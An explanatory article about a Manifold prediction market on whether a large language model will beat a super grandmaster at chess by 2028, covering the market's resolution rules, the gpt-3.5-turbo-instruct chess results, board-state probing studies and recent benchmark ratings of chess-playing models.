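# The Manifold market on whether a large language model will beat a super grandmaster at chess by the end of 2028

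## What does the market ask, and what would count as a win?

Manifold is a website where people bet play money, called mana (Ṁ), on future events. In February 2023 a user named MP opened a market there on whether a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, would beat one of the world's best chess players by the end of 2028. It became by far the most heavily traded of MP's markets. By March 2026 the betting on Manifold's *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess* had reached Ṁ1.9 million, at a price of 48%, meaning that bettors gave the language model a 48% chance. In June 2026 Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, a list of MP's markets, showed 2,172 traders and a price of 42%, the latest known. The market was still open then, and nobody seems to have reported a qualifying win since.

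### Language models, chess engines and ratings

Chess engines, which are programs that only play chess, have beaten the best humans since the 1990s. An engine such as Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero keeps an exact record of the board, generates the legal moves, searches through sequences of replies, and scores the positions it reaches. It cannot play an illegal move because it picks only from the legal ones.

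A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained mainly to predict text. Its training text includes many chess games in written notation, where "Nf3" means that a knight moves to the square f3, so it can continue a list of moves with a plausible next one. It has to work out where the pieces are from the moves alone, and if it loses track, nothing in an ordinary chat stops it from giving an illegal move. A reasoning model is an LLM trained to write out its reasoning at length before it answers, so it can try a line of play and check it before choosing a move.

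Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings gives the expected score between the players. For the weaker of the two it is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the stronger player's rating minus the weaker player's. With a gap of 400 points the denominator is 1 + 10, so the weaker player expects 1/11 of a point per game, or about 9%. A gap of 200 gives 24%, and no gap gives 50%. A draw counts as half a point, so an expected score of 9% is less than a 9% chance of winning: somebody who wins 5 games in 100 and draws 8 also scores 9%. For this market the distinction matters, since a draw with a grandmaster earns the YES side nothing.

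Chess ratings are comparable only within the same pool of players. The International Chess Federation, FIDE, rates official over-the-board play, while the website Lichess rates games on its own server, so a 2,000 rating from one isn't equivalent to a 2,000 from the other. The market's threshold is a classical rating of 2,700, and players earn classical ratings in long tournament games. Grandmaster is the highest title in chess, and players informally call the few dozen people in the world rated above 2,700 super grandmasters.

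### How bets become a price

Traders on Manifold buy YES or NO shares. Each YES share pays Ṁ1 if the market resolves YES and nothing otherwise, and NO shares work the other way round. At a price of 42%, a YES share costs about Ṁ0.42, so a trader who thinks the chance is 60% expects to profit by buying YES, which pushes the price up.

A bet usually doesn't need a second trader on the other side, because it can be filled from a pool of shares by formula. In the simplest case, the number of YES shares in the pool times the number of NO shares must stay the same after each trade, and the price of YES is the number of NO shares divided by the total. Suppose the pool holds 100 of each, making the price 50%, and someone bets Ṁ50 on YES. The Ṁ50 becomes 50 YES and 50 NO shares. The NO shares go into the pool, bringing its NO total to 150. To keep the product at 10,000, the pool's YES shares must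 fall to 66.7, so the bettor receives 33.3 from the pool in addition to the original 50. The bettor ends up with 83.3 YES shares at an average cost of Ṁ0.60, and the new price is 150/216.7, or 69%.

A bet moves the price less when the market's pool is deeper. On the market's page before 2025, a bet of Ṁ250 moved the price from 57% to 59%. Traders can also post limit orders, which are standing offers at a fixed price. One trader offered to buy Ṁ25,000 of NO at 55%, and buyers of YES have to fill an offer like that before they can push the price above 55%.

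### The wording of 2023

In the original description, MP wrote that the market resolves YES if an LLM beats a super grandmaster "while playing blind chess by 2028". MP also warned that they would ignore "fun games", at their own discretion. MP's example was a game that Hikaru Nakamura, an American super grandmaster, loses to ChatGPT because he played the Bongcloud, a joke opening that brings the king out on the second move.

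The market's title now reads "by EOY 2028" (end of year), and CoinRithm's page of the same title lists 1 January 2029 as the closing date, so a game in December 2028 would still be in time. The description still uses the older wording, "by 2028", which could mean before the year begins.

On 28 March 2023, six weeks after opening the market, MP wrote that it had grown fast while its description was unclear. MP explained that the market was meant to find out whether a program with general intelligence could handle chess without having been built for it, and two rules followed from that aim.

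MP would decide whether a program is an LLM by what its makers and the press call it. A model that its makers market as a chess engine, or that the mainstream press calls one, is unlikely to qualify. This probably excludes Stockfish and similar engines, as well as any neural network marketed as a chess program, even if its architecture closely resembles a language model's.

Under MP's other rule, the model may write as much as it likes while choosing a move, but it may use nothing "beyond what is already in the weights", the numbers set by training. It may therefore use opening theory it has memorised but may not look openings up in a database. A trader named JacobPfau asked about Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. A reply in the thread accepted it, provided the whole search takes place in the model's own text.

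Because these rules changed what people had bet on, MP offered a refund to anyone who felt betrayed and had open bets by that day. MP also said the market "will require judgement" and promised not to bet on it.

### The rulings of 2025

The description includes dated updates from January 2025 onward. Each is labeled "AI summary of creator comment", meaning that software condensed a comment MP wrote in the discussion below the market. Where a summary differs from the original comment, the comment should be the better guide, though most people who open the page will read only the summary.

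The update of 21 January covers what counts as an LLM. A trader, BrandonNorman, had objected that by MP's standard anybody could write "LLM" on the side of a box and have it count. MP answered that if The Verge, a technology news site, reported on the box as an LLM that beats a super grandmaster, the market would resolve YES. The summary turned this into a requirement that reputable outlets, and not just the program's makers, recognise it as an LLM. BrandonNorman replied that MP was appealing to an authority he did not respect. The rule keeps out a chess engine with an added chat window, as long as journalists notice. It works less well for a hybrid such as Queen, which Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes as a small language model with a network from Leela Chess Zero inside it.

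Blind chess ordinarily means playing without sight of the board. The market's definition dates from 14 June and, according to the AI summary, requires the grandmaster and the LLM to communicate their moves in standard notation. That allows a game typed into a chat window and rules out one where the model looks at pictures of a board. It is much less clear whether the grandmaster may look at a board, and traders argued about this in July. SorenJ took the summary to mean that notation was enough and that the grandmaster could have a board. JimHays answered that the blind condition applied to both players and that the AI summary was "a bad one". An older reply in the thread supports him, describing both sides as having no view of the board and tracking the position mentally.

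MP's later remarks suggest the opposite, or at least a more lenient reading. Slashdot's *ChatGPT Loses in a Game of Chess Against Magnus Carlsen* reports that in July 2025 Carlsen, the former world champion, posted screenshots of a game he had won against ChatGPT, which resigned. Some time afterwards MP wrote that Carlsen had played ChatGPT "with the exact requirements of this market", apparently meaning this game. If so, an informal game in a chat window is good enough. The remark does not quite settle the dispute over the board, because MP did not say whether it mattered that Carlsen could see one.

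The update of 6 September dealt with three things at once:

- There is no constraint on the time control. Classical, rapid, blitz and casual online games all count.
- The bar for dismissing a game as a "fun game" is high. An odd opening or quick, unpretentious play does not disqualify it, so the Bongcloud example now looks like the extreme case and not the typical one.
- The opponent must hold the grandmaster title and have a classical rating of 2,700 or higher.

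Beating a grandmaster rated 2,650 would therefore not count as a win, even if he is one of the best blitz players alive. It is unclear from the update whether a retired player who was once rated above 2,700 would qualify as an opponent.

Fast games do not necessarily favour the LLM. In an earlier discussion on the market's page, somebody suggested that an LLM could already win at the very fastest speeds. Another trader then timed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It took two to four seconds a move without reasoning, and would have run out of time on its sixth move in a game of 15 seconds a side. None of the rulings requires the two players to have the same time limit, so a game in which the grandmaster plays quickly and the model thinks for an hour over each move seems to be within the rules, unless MP used the fun-game clause against it.

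On 11 September MP confirmed that reasoning models are allowed, subject to the other criteria. One of those is recognition by the press, and a trader has worried that journalists might one day call such models something other than LLMs.

The most generous ruling came two days later. An LLM may start parallel copies of itself, with the same weights, to judge candidate moves or search a tree of variations, and those copies may start their own. MP regards all this as internal reasoning. One copy could propose five moves, five others could each look for the best reply to one of them, and so on. A chess engine searches in roughly the same way, but with a fast scoring function instead of a language model. In the summary, the LLM coordinates the copies. If a program written by humans coordinated them, kept track of the board and discarded bad branches, it would be harder to say that no outside tool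 had helped.

The latest ruling as of March 2026, made on 20 December 2025, closed a loophole that traders had been asking about for more than a year. An LLM could write a chess engine during the game and let it choose the moves. MP ruled this out, writing that the interest was in playing at super-grandmaster level as an emerging characteristic "of the LLM itself". Together with the ruling on copies, this means that a model may work through a search algorithm step by step in its own text but may not run the same algorithm in a Python interpreter.

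The criteria don't require a match. A trader asked in January 2025 whether a single game would be enough, and MP seems never to have answered directly, but the description mentions only beating a super grandmaster, and casual online games count. One win is enough regardless of how many games the model loses, so playing more games raises the chance of success. If a model had a 5% chance of winning each game and the games were independent, its chance of winning at least one of 20 games would be 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%.

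### What the rules leave open

The most obvious gap in the criteria is what happens if the model makes an illegal move. When one trader asked about this, another assumed that tournament rules would apply, with a time penalty for each illegal move and the loss of the game at the third. FIDE's current laws are stricter, and a player loses at the second. MP does not appear to have ruled on it. In a casual game the human can point out the mistake and let the model try again, but it is unclear whether a win after several such corrections would count. Someone also asked in 2025 whether software may restrict the model's output to legal moves, and got no answer.

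It is also unsettled what the model may see. Under the June ruling, the players exchange moves in notation, which suggests that the model gets only the moves. But a position can also be given as text in a format called FEN, which describes where every piece stands in a single line. If a user pasted the FEN into the chat before each turn, the model wouldn't have to track the board itself. AdamK, an active trader, read "blind" as excluding only pictures, which would allow this. A commenter in early 2026 assumed that LLMs "need to keep track of the board in our market", which would rule it out. Both readings would allow a model to write out the position for itself in its own working.

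MP seems to treat special training in chess as a grey area, judging by a long reply in the older comments whose wording suggests MP wrote it. A trader had asked about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a narrower set of examples, in this case grandmaster games. The writer would not distinguish between fine-tuning by an AI company and fine-tuning by outsiders, and offered a rough test, which is that a model that can no longer talk about anything but chess is a chess engine. If a model could beat Fabiano Caruana, another American super grandmaster, but didn't know the capital of France, and its makers did not call it an engine, the writer's answer was "we see what we do". The writer also did not want to encourage anybody to fine-tune an open model just to force a resolution. In another reply in the thread, the aim is described as testing a general LLM with no chess-specific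 training, which is much stricter. In January 2025 a trader asked about a model that trains itself on data including chess games, and the answer was "idk".

If a well-known chatbot won cleanly in a serious game played in notation, MP would have little to decide. In almost any other case, the outcome would depend on how MP alone interprets a few comments. MP has promised not to bet, which removes one reason to distrust that interpretation.

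### Bayesian's version of the question

The user Bayesian opened a smaller market with the same title, *Will a large language model beat a super grandmaster playing chess*, but different rules. It had 73 traders, about Ṁ12,000 in bets and a price of 62% in a version from August 2025 or later. It leaves the format of the game open, so the grandmaster may play blindfold or sit at a board while somebody relays the moves. It also includes AI summaries, which Bayesian says are not binding.

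| Point | MP's market | Bayesian's market |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Blind chess, with moves in notation | Any |
| Opponent | Grandmaster title, classical rating of 2,700 or more | FIDE rating of 2,700 or more, trying to win |
| Clock | No constraint | Some time control, at least 30 seconds; no games over many days |
| Copies of the same model | Allowed | Allowed |
| Engines and code | Not allowed | Not allowed, nor is a calculator |
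| Output limited to legal moves | No ruling | Bayesian leans towards allowing it |
| Chess specialist inside the model | No explicit ruling | Not allowed if it is not an LLM |

The time rule came out of an argument with another user, IsaacKing, who pointed out that a model allowed to call copies of itself without limit could in principle explore the whole tree of possible games. He thought games of 10 to 60 minutes would be hardest for an LLM, because it would benefit from its perfect memory in longer games and from its speed in shorter ones. Bayesian did not adopt that range and excluded only extremely short and extremely long games.

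Bayesian went into more detail about hybrids than MP has. A system whose parts train together and specialise on their own would probably count, but one that sends chess questions to a separately trained chess model probably would not. Every part should be able to use a human language as well as chess notation.

Most wins that would count for MP's market would also count for Bayesian's, the main exception being a game in which the model had days to think. But traders have more than once raised the possibility that an LLM becomes good enough to beat super grandmasters at an ordinary board, and none of them then sees any point in playing it blind. In that case Bayesian's market would resolve YES, but MP's would resolve NO on the strict reading of blind chess.

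## Why did gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct play better than the chat models of its time?

In September 2023, seven months after MP opened the market, OpenAI released the language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Users soon noticed that it played chess far better than GPT-4, OpenAI's best chat model at the time. Both models are now obsolete, but tests of them in 2023 and 2024 gave traders the first good evidence that a program trained on text could play a decent game. People disagreed for more than a year about why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was better.

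### How a text predictor plays

gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was a completion model, which means that it took any piece of text and continued it. A chat model starts out the same way, but its makers train it further to answer messages in a conversation.

A user gets a move from a completion model by giving it an unfinished game record. *Playing chess with large language models* (Carlini, 2023) used PGN, the format in which most online databases store games. The text began with a header naming Garry Kasparov as White, rated 2900, and Magnus Carlsen as Black, rated 2800, followed by the moves so far. If the text stops after "1. e4", a likely continuation is "e5", which becomes the model's move. Carlini's program then added White's reply and sent the whole record again.

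Nothing in this procedure is designed to win. When Carlini gave the model a game in which White had played the Bongcloud, the model brought its own king out too, one of the worst replies available. He guessed that people who play the Bongcloud are usually joking, and that their opponents in the recorded games tend to join in.

### The tests of 2023

Slatton (2023), a programmer who had failed to get even 1,000 Elo out of GPT-4, posted his results with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on 18 September. The model beat level 4 of Stockfish on Lichess, which he put at 1,700 Elo, and lost respectably to level 5, at about 2,000. He copied the moves by hand, so he played only a few games. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, wrote code to play 150 games against Stockfish and 30 against GPT-4. He estimated the model's strength at about 1,800, and 99.7% of its 8,000 moves were legal. According to *rauno's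 shortform*, a note on a discussion forum, many of GPT-4's losses to the model came from illegal moves.

Carlini connected the model to Lichess so anyone could play against it. It beat him, and he saw no illegal moves among the few thousand it made, but he didn't report a rating for it. He also tried it on several thousand Lichess puzzles, in which the player must find the winning moves in a position from a real game. It solved one rated 2600 and failed others that he considered trivial.

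Computer scientist Mathieu Acher (2023) ran the most careful test in *Debunking the Chessboard*. He spent $100 on games between four OpenAI models and versions of Stockfish weakened to estimated ratings of 1,300 to 2,000. He also calculated ratings with every illegal move counted as a lost game.

| Model | Type | Games against Stockfish | Games with an illegal move | Estimated Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
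| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Completion | 439 | 70 (16%) | 1,696 |
| GPT-4 | Chat | 94 | 30 (32%) | 1,305 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | Chat | 30 | 28 (93%) | Too few legal games |
| text-davinci-003 | Completion | 52 | 51 (98%) | Too few legal games |

The 16% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct overstates how often it broke the rules. In 49 of the 70 games, the "illegal move" was the text "1-0", which in PGN records a win for White. The model was nearly always playing Black when it wrote this, usually in a hopeless position, so it had in effect resigned. Most of the rest were promotions that didn't name the new piece, or the beginning of a written comment. Acher found only eight moves that broke the rules of movement, such as moving a pinned piece or jumping over another piece. Almost all of GPT-4's errors were of this kind.

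Acher got a rating of 1,743 after excluding games with illegal moves, and settled on 1,750, give or take 50. That isn't a FIDE rating, because it is based on estimates for weakened versions of Stockfish, whose strength depends on the software version and the hardware. The model's rating also depends on its temperature, which controls how often it picks something other than the most likely continuation. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.8 lowered the rating by more than 200 points.

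### Why rare illegal moves spoil many games

Only 0.3% of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's moves in Acher's games were illegal, and for GPT-4 it was 0.66%. These rates sound harmless, but a game gives the model dozens of chances to go wrong. If each move is illegal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one illegal move in n moves is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each move has a 0.5% chance of being illegal, a 40-move game has an 18% chance (1 − 0.995^40) of containing at least one illegal move. At 0.3% per move and 50 moves, about the average length of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's games, the chance is 14%, close to the 16% that Acher counted.

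The 18% falls to less than 2% if a player loses only at the second illegal move, as under FIDE's current laws. The lower figure is probably too low, because a model that has made one illegal move after losing track of the board is likely to make another soon.

### Dynomight's experiments

In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight tested 13 models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct did well, and nearly all the others lost badly, even though OpenAI and its competitors had released much stronger models by then. Forfeits for illegal moves don't explain the losses, at least for OpenAI's models, because Dynomight gave those models up to ten attempts at a legal move and picked one at random if they all failed.

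A follow-up came a week later. Willison (2024), in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*, describes how Dynomight got much better play out of GPT-4o, a chat model, in three ways:

- putting three examples of good answers into the prompt;
- telling the model to write out the whole game so far before adding its move;
- fine-tuning it on chess.

With the right combination of tricks, GPT-4o became almost as good at chess as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. Having the model copy out the game before it moves probably helps because its next move is then, once again, the continuation of a game record. Giving the models a list of the legal moves made them play worse.

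### A hidden engine?

Many readers of Dynomight's first post suspected that OpenAI had cheated by having gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct recognise chess notation and pass the game to an ordinary chess engine. If so, traders would have learned nothing from its results, because MP's rules exclude engines.

The way it played makes it very unlikely that an engine was choosing its moves. It made illegal moves and answered the Bongcloud with another Bongcloud, which an engine would not do. An engine's choice of move also depends almost entirely on the current position, not on how that position arose. Carlini took puzzle positions and generated a different sequence of moves leading to each one, legal but absurd. The model did only half as well with the absurd sequences as with the original ones.

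A commenter on Hacker News, derefr, proposed that the model might instead hand chess over to a second language model trained mostly on chess. Such a model could make all the mistakes above, so they are not evidence against the proposal. The better objection is that GPT-4o came close to the same level with suitable prompts, and that much smaller networks can learn to play reasonably well just by reading games. Nobody outside OpenAI could check directly whether there was a second model.

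### Chat training, prompts and data

Acher blamed chat training, and called his results the first solid evidence that it makes GPT worse at a well-defined problem. His comparison couldn't establish that, because GPT-4 and gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct were different models, and GPT-4 got the game as a series of chat messages while gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct got it as a single block of text. Being a completion model wasn't enough to play well, since text-davinci-003 was one too and broke the rules in nearly every game.

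Later experiments suggest that chat training left most of the skill in place but made it harder to elicit. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation*, a post from a research training program in the winter of 2023–24, describes fine-tuning the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo on chess. The model played much better when given the game as one block of moves than when the moves alternated between user and assistant. An OpenAI employee had also posted about fine-tuning the model, and Dynomight understood the post to mean that about 100 examples, far too few to teach a network chess from scratch, brought it up to the level of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

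The prompt can't fully explain the better play, because other companies' models played badly even as plain completion models. rauno points out that the difference between base models, which have had no chat training, and chat models was much smaller outside OpenAI's family. The most likely reason is the training data. In a December 2023 paper, which Willison quotes, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's training data included PGN games by players rated 1800 or higher. OpenAI has not said whether it also trained gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct on these games, but it would be odd to use them for only one of the two models.

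Data and format probably both mattered. OpenAI's models had been trained on many good games, and the completion format let the model use what it had learned. One person quoted in Slatton's thread suspected that OpenAI had trained for chess because somebody had added a chess test to its public collection of benchmarks six months earlier, but the only evidence for that was the timing.

### A model that had read nothing but chess

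If reading games is enough, a network trained on nothing else should also learn to play. In *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, Karvonen (2024) trained such a network only to predict the next character in PGN records. It had 50 million parameters (adjustable numbers), which is tiny for a language model. After a day of training on four consumer graphics cards, it played at about 1,300 Elo and 99.8% of its moves were legal. After a few more days, it reached 1,500. MP's market would presumably exclude it as a chess-only program, but it shows that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct needed no trick to reach 1,750.

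Karvonen checked 100 of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's games and found that by the tenth move none matched a game in the training data, so the model was not replaying memorized games either.

Karvonen used linear probes to test whether the network kept track of the board. A linear probe is a simple classifier that tries to read one fact from the numbers inside the network while it predicts a move. He trained a separate probe for each of the 64 squares to tell which piece, if any, stood there. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) reports that the best probes correctly classified 99.6% of squares in games the network had not seen. Probes on an untrained network reached 75%, mostly because so many squares are empty and easy to guess. If errors were independent, the probes would get all 64 squares right only 77% of the time, even with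 99.6% accuracy on each.

A probe might pick up information that the network doesn't use, so Karvonen also edited the internal board. He chose a piece the network was about to move and erased it from the network's internal numbers, leaving the written game unchanged. If the network relied on the internal board, it should choose moves that would be legal without that piece. This happened 92% of the time, compared with about 41% without the edit. This is good evidence that the internal board helps determine the moves, at least in this small network. Nobody has run the test on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, because OpenAI never released its weights.

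The same network also estimated the players' skill. Karvonen's *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that after 20 random opening moves, a probe for skill classified 99.4% of the players as weak. This was a reasonable estimate, since strong players do not open at random, and the network then predicted the moves of weak players. When Karvonen shifted its internal numbers towards high skill, its win rate from these positions against the weakest Stockfish rose from 17% to 43%. The same effect may explain why gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played so much worse after Carlini's absurd move sequences, though he thought they might simply have made it lose track of the pieces.

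### Generalisation or memorisation?

More recent work is less favourable to chess-trained language models. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, trained a network half the size of Karvonen's on about 13 million positions, nearly all from puzzles, each paired with its best move. On 300 unseen checkmate puzzles, the network found the right move in 85% of positions. ChessGPT, a language model more than 100 times larger and trained on games, puzzles and chess websites, found it in 28%. On a wider range of puzzles, the small network scored 70% and C1-4B, a newer chess-trained language model, scored 54%, although they were not tested on exactly the same puzzles.

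Tang concludes that pattern-matching largely explains the high puzzle scores that others had taken as signs of understanding. The small network can only solve puzzles, so a good score on them does not show much more than skill at puzzles. Another version, trained on positions from games between engines, got only 2% of the puzzles right and usually failed to produce a legal move. But it was trained on about 1/240 as many positions, which weakens the comparison.

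Tang's results do not contradict Karvonen's. Tang tested neither Karvonen's network nor gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, and a program can follow the board accurately while choosing its moves based on similar positions it has seen. "Memorisation" also seems too strong a word for solving puzzles that were not in the training data. But Tang's results are a good reason not to infer strength in full games from puzzle scores.

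### What traders could learn in 2023

The episode gave traders a reason to distrust the videos in which ChatGPT moved pieces through one another, because a chatbot's bad result could mean that nobody had found the right way to prompt it. Even people who took ChatGPT's chess seriously had underestimated it. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT*, a 2023 post, put it at around 1,000 Elo with a good prompt, and its author later added a note that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played at 1,800 to 2,000.

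The model's play was much weaker evidence that a language model could beat a super grandmaster. Even if Acher's 1,750 were a FIDE rating, a player with that rating would be expected to score only about 0.004 points per game against a 2,700 opponent. It was also unclear whether imitating human games could close that gap. The model did not play like a world champion when the header listed Carlsen with a rating of 2885, and it played at the same level when Acher replaced him with an invented player rated 2737.

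Slatton noticed that after gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct blundered, it could often predict how Stockfish would punish the mistake, so he thought a little search might lift its rating above 2,000. MP would later allow a model to search in its own text. But in 2023 there was little sign that this would work. Slatton had asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before moving, and it still lost badly to an engine that looked only one move ahead.

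## How well do current models play, and how far is that from 2,700?

The strongest chess player among the general-purpose language models tested so far is Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*, rated 39 models in November from 8,838 games of chess. The models played one another on Game Arena, a platform of Google DeepMind and Kaggle. These are some of the results:

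| Model | Chess rating in Game Arena | Tokens written per move |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1648 | 16,255 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1459 | 11,455 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1437 | 6,684 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1315 | 9,176 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1315 | 2,231 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1134 | 6,128 |
| o3 | 931 | 19,572 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 701 | 7,100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 7,244 |

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one, so the last column shows roughly how long each model reasoned. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra is not on the list and doesn't seem to have a published chess rating elsewhere.

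These ratings aren't on the human scale. The weakest model is set at zero, so only the differences between ratings are meaningful. Gemini 4 Carbon leads GPT-6 Astra by 211 points, which implies that it would score about 77% in games between the two.

A model's general ability is a poor predictor of how well it plays chess. Claude Fable 5.2 ranked third across the platform's ten games but eighth at chess, behind six Google models and GPT-6 Astra. Long reasoning doesn't guarantee good moves either, since o3 wrote more per move than Gemini 4 Carbon but was rated about 700 points lower.

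### How often models still break the rules

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) sets out the platform's chess rules and reports an earlier tournament between 11 models available in February 2026. Each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour. On every turn the model got the current position in FEN and all the moves so far in PGN, but no list of legal moves. If it proposed an illegal move, the program told it only that the move was invalid. It could then try three more times, and lost the game if all three tries were also illegal.

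The best models rarely needed a second try. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game, and GPT-5.2 usually needed fewer than one. Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten. In games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half, probably because the models had memorised common openings. A frequent error was leaving the king in check.

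Move quality followed the same pattern. Stockfish rated the models about equal in the opening, and the gaps between them widened in the middlegame. The models nearly always played the Sicilian Defence when they could choose the opening, so the organisers also ran a tournament that started from 20 different popular openings, and the ranking hardly changed.

Gemini 3 Pro led in February with 1325 points, 28 more than Gemini 3 Flash. In the November list, Gemini 4 Carbon is 433 points ahead of Gemini 3 Flash. The best general model therefore gained roughly 400 points on this scale in nine months.

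### Where the models stood in 2025

Progress looks even faster when measured from an earlier starting point. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 models against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. A human beginner should beat that opponent easily, but most of the models could not beat it consistently. Reasoning models won 45% of their games on average, and the other models won less than 1%.

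Most of the failures had little to do with strategy. A model could request a text diagram of the board, request the legal moves, or make a move, but it got no history of the game. It lost if it failed to give a valid action three times in a row or went ten conversation turns without moving. Models without reasoning training lost 72% of their games in these ways, compared with 24% for reasoning models. Only o3, at its medium reasoning setting, won all 30 games.

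The best models then played Dragon 1, a chess engine with adjustable strength. o3 at its low setting reached 758 on a scale based on the website chess.com, slightly above the site's average user. *LLM Chess Leaderboard*, the project's website, warns that a chess.com rating can't be compared with a FIDE rating. The figure also can't be compared with the 1,750 that Acher estimated for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct in 2023, although it is hard to believe that o3 at this setting was the better player.

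Kaggle opened Game Arena in August 2025 with an exhibition knockout between eight models, which o3 won. The Spectator's chess column called the play in games between language models "woeful", but noted that most of the games at least ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves.

### A rating on a human scale

The most useful comparison with grandmasters comes from a Princeton paper, *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) had each model play 32 games, four against each of eight chess engines. They used Leela networks of known strength to place the results on the Lichess rating scale, where the engines ranged from 1978 to 2865. All the general models used high reasoning effort and received the position in FEN.

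| Player | Estimated Lichess rating |
|---|---|
| Median grandmaster | 2730 |
| Median international master | 2560 |
| Median FIDE master | 2470 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2071 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1822 |

The human figures are blitz ratings, from games with only a few minutes per player. The models' ratings are rough because games with GPT-5.6 Sol often cost more than $15 each, and 32 games is a small sample. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating could be off by about 175 points in either direction, by the usual formula for the error of an Elo estimate. The order of the three models is more certain, since it is the same in Game Arena.

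Taking 2201 at face value, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 529 points below the median grandmaster. Its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(529/400)) = 1/22, or about 4.5%

Two wins and five draws in 100 games would give a score of 4.5%, so the chance of winning a game is less than 4.5%, perhaps only half that.

The market's opponent is much stronger than the median grandmaster. Only a few dozen of the roughly 1,900 grandmasters reach the market's threshold of 2,700, which is a classical rating and not comparable to the 2730 Lichess rating in the table. If a super grandmaster would be rated 3,000 at blitz on Lichess, which seems a reasonable guess, Gemini 3.1 Pro is 800 points behind and its expected score is 1/101, or about 1%.

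The gap looks smaller when measured move by move. Bhaskar and colleagues also gave the models 1,000 positions from human games and counted a move as a mistake if it lowered the expected win rate by at least 10 percentage points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's first choice was a mistake in 11% of the positions and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 13%. At that rate, Gemini would make four or five mistakes in a 40-move game, and one is usually enough for a super grandmaster to win.

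Gemini 4 Carbon, the newest model, should do better, though nobody seems to have tested it against opponents with human-scale ratings. We can roughly estimate its Lichess rating using the three models that appear in both studies. Gemini 3.1 Pro is 614 points above GPT-5.6 Luna in Game Arena but only 379 above it on the Lichess scale, so Game Arena may exaggerate differences, or the two studies may have used different reasoning settings. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 333 points in Game Arena. If that lead carries over in full, its Lichess rating would be about 2,530, and if it shrinks in the same proportion, about 2,400. Its expected score against a 3,000-rated opponent would then be between 3% and 6%. This estimate rests on two uncertain measurements, but it suggests that Gemini 4 Carbon is several times as likely as Gemini 3.1 Pro to take points from a super grandmaster.

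Informal tests add little evidence. In *ChatGPT is about FIDE 1600*, a blogger reports that GPT-5.5 beat Stockfish level 6 after a few attempts. His estimate of 1600 is a guess based on that one win.

### Why Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a rating of 1149

Gemini 3.1 Pro has a rating of 1149 on a benchmark called ChessBench, more than 1,000 points below the Princeton estimate. *ChessBench* (2026), an essay Anthropic's Claude wrote in July about the benchmark's results, reports this rating, describes it as novice strength, and attributes it to the models' failure to keep track of the board.

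| Test | What the model gets | After an illegal move | Scale | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolasani and colleagues | Board and legal moves on request, no history | Three attempts | chess.com | Low to high |
| Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues | FEN and all moves so far | Three retries, then a loss | Weakest model at 0 | Makers' default settings |
| Bhaskar and colleagues | FEN, including earlier positions | Not reported | Lichess | High |
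| *ChessBench* | Not reported | Apparently an immediate loss | Its own | Not reported |

How each benchmark treats illegal moves probably matters most. ChessBench calculates a model's "coherence" by multiplying the share of its moves that are legal by the share of its games with no illegal moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's coherence is 0.81, so it makes an illegal move in at most 19% of its games. That agrees well with Game Arena, where its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game. The error rate may be much the same in both benchmarks, but in Game Arena the model gets another try after an illegal move.

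Forfeits lower a model's rating more when its opponents are weak. Against an equal opponent, forfeiting 19% of games lowers the expected score from 50% to about 40%, a drop of 67 rating points. Against weak opponents, the model can score at most 81%, however well it plays, and the Elo formula converts 81% to a lead of only 252 points. If ChessBench's models mostly played weak opponents, their ratings could not rise far above those opponents' ratings.

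Forfeits can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence on ChessBench, 0.915, but is rated 120 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro. The rest of the difference from Princeton's estimate presumably comes from the scale and the reasoning settings. Kolasani and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved a model's results against the random player by up to 20 percentage points.

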